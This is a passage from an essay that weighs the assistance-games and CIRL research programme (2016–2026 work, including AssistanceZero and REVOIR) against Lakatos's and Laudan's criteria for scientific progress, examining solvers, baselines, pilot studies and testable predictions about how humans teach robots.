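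The 2025 method, AssistanceZero, took its search from a program for chess and Go, but that doesn't count against it. Lakatos described a similar case in chemistry. In 1815 William Prout claimed that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chemists measured chlorine at 35.5. About a century later, Rutherford's school explained the mismatch by showing that some elements are mixtures that chemical methods can't separate. Rutherford's school was working on a different programme, but Lakatos still counted the explanation as a success for Prout's.

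It matters whether the borrowed method is connected to CIRL's core. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problems as well as to the 2016 paper, so not all the credit belongs to CIRL. But AssistanceZero uses the core idea, since it plans under uncertainty about the goal.

Finally, the programme's supporters chose most of its tests. Malik and colleagues designed the cooking game, though they adapted their rover game from a standard benchmark. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the building game partly so that an assistant could help in many ways, some of which need little knowledge of the goal. Such a game can show which assistant helps most, but not how often everyday tasks offer the same opportunities to help.

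This complaint applies less to the 2026 work. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on two benchmarks from other research groups. For the household tasks, they took the rival methods' scores from the benchmark's paper. They had REVOIR ask all its questions before it started to act, while the rival methods could ask at any time, and REVOIR still satisfied more of the users' preferences.

### The case for progress

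If the cook who waits is only another example of something already known, the theory's supporters can find a better candidate for a novel fact in the same paper. When Malik and colleagues paired robots with humans they weren't designed for, whether the human taught mattered far more than whether the robot expected her to. The 2016 results gave no reason to expect this. It also fits what Milli and Dragan found a year after Malik's paper, when a literal robot did about as well as a pragmatic one on routes chosen by real people. The finding is unwelcome to anyone who wants to build pragmatic robots, but it can still pass Lakatos's test.

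The supporter can also credit the 2018 update with allowing for humans who make mistakes, though part of that credit belongs to Fisac and colleagues' 2017 solver. Malik and colleagues added other kinds of error, including a bias towards waiting, which they modelled as a reward of 0.25 for every turn the human waits. They also claimed that their method, unlike the 2017 one, guarantees an optimal solution, but because of the pruning problem, their proof covers only rational humans.

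The 2018 pilot with 12 people was a real test in at least one respect, because its predictions could have failed and partly did. Malik and colleagues predicted that people would succeed more often with the CIRL robot across games of varying difficulty. The result was not statistically significant, though they still called it "some evidence" for the prediction. They also predicted an advantage on the more complex games, but it appeared only in the hardest one. As they predicted, people rated the CIRL robot higher on every scale, from fluency to trust.

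The 2025 study is much better evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues write that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings, so success was unlikely given what was known before, as Lakatos required. AssistanceZero saved the participants work, though they could easily have found it as useless as the fine-tuned assistant.

Lakatos also held that a theory is refuted only when a better one replaces it, so the choice of rival matters. The 2025 study compared the method with only a weak rival and had no full RLHF baseline, so it gives stronger evidence that the method works than that it works better than the usual alternatives.

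### Which tests needed which solver

A solver opens a new test only if nobody could have run the test without it. Some of the 2018 results don't meet this condition. Value iteration, which ran out of time with three ingredients, computes plans for every possible belief, but a simpler program could start from the empty counter and the initial belief and search forward through the 2016 coordinator's options. In a two-step game, it would try every pair of a decision rule and a robot action for the first step, then every pair for the second step after each move the human might make.

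In the example of the cook who waits, which has two recipes and three ingredients, the coordinator has 64 actions and the whole search covers about 7,000 combinations. The hardest game in the pilot had five recipes, so the coordinator has 4,096 actions and the search covers at most about 67 million combinations. An ordinary computer can check that many easily. These counts are not from the 2018 paper, but they show that both results could have been found using the 2016 theory, though the new update made them easier to find.

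The update matters more in longer games. A third step would multiply the 67 million combinations by up to 16,000, to about a trillion. But the pilot's games had only two steps, so Malik and colleagues used only simulated humans in the games where the update was most useful.

Forward search could never have handled the building game, and PPO had failed at it. The 2025 study therefore needed a new method, though perhaps not all of AssistanceZero. A simpler assistant could use the same predictions of the house and place any block that was more likely to be right than wrong, without searching ahead. The paper's main comparisons don't include such an assistant. If it did equally well, AssistanceZero's success would be due to predicting the goal rather than solving the game.

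The conversational tests of 2026 needed neither of the earlier solvers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that the methods of Malik and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues can't be applied when goals and messages are in ordinary language. REVOIR's central calculation, the value of information, comes from 1960s decision theory. Assistance games contributed the problem setup, with a hidden intention and a shared reward that includes a penalty for taking up the user's time.

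### Verdicts on 2018, 2025 and 2026

The 2018 update mostly repaired the theory, but the repair wasn't a sign of degeneration. In a degenerating programme, researchers invent hypotheses to explain away facts that contradict it, and in 2018 there was no failed prediction to explain away. The obstacle was computational, like Newton's difficulty in treating planets as balls rather than points. On Laudan's measure the gain is small, because the update removed a problem that the 2016 reduction had created and allowed for more kinds of human error, but introduced a new problem with pruning. It did little to open new tests at the time, since the one trial with people used games that a simpler search could have solved.

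The 2025 work was progressive by both of Lakatos's conditions, though the evidence comes from only one game and 16 people. It led to a risky prediction about how real people would fare, and the prediction came true. The result supports the core idea of a machine that is uncertain about its goal. It doesn't support the assumption that people will teach, because AssistanceZero's model of the human plans as if the assistant will do nothing.

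Work in 2026 has produced new predictions faster than it has confirmed them. According to the value-of-information calculation, an assistant should ask fewer questions when users can easily correct it. In tests with a small language model, REVOIR did so, while all the rival methods asked more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that a reasoning model asked for very few clarifications when they let it reason longer, which suggests that more computation alone won't teach a model when to ask. But all the users were simulated, so these results can't yet count as empirical progress in serving people.

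Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made a mathematical contribution. Lakatos would have given the programme credit for it, as he did for calculus, but their mathematics implies nothing about how people behave.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer the clearest prediction about people, and testing it wouldn't require an advanced solver. In their block-building game, someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot starts on top half the time, while someone who is teaching the robot always starts there. An experimenter could ask one group to build the tall shape alone and another to build it with a robot that doesn't know the goal, then compare how often each group starts on top.

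The test would be fair only if the experimenter fixed the auxiliary assumptions in advance. In their model, the prediction depends on both the human's own β and the β of the literal robot she expects. Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of 0.2. By their formulas, if the robot's β is 1, a human who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points by starting on top, and will do so 90% of the time if her own β is about 5. If the robot's β is 10, she gains only 0.0025 points, and would need a β of about 860 to start on top as often. Unless the experimenter had estimated both values beforehand, perhaps from a different task, a supporter could blame any failure to teach on the wrong β. Lakatos criticised this kind of after-the-event explanation in Marxism.
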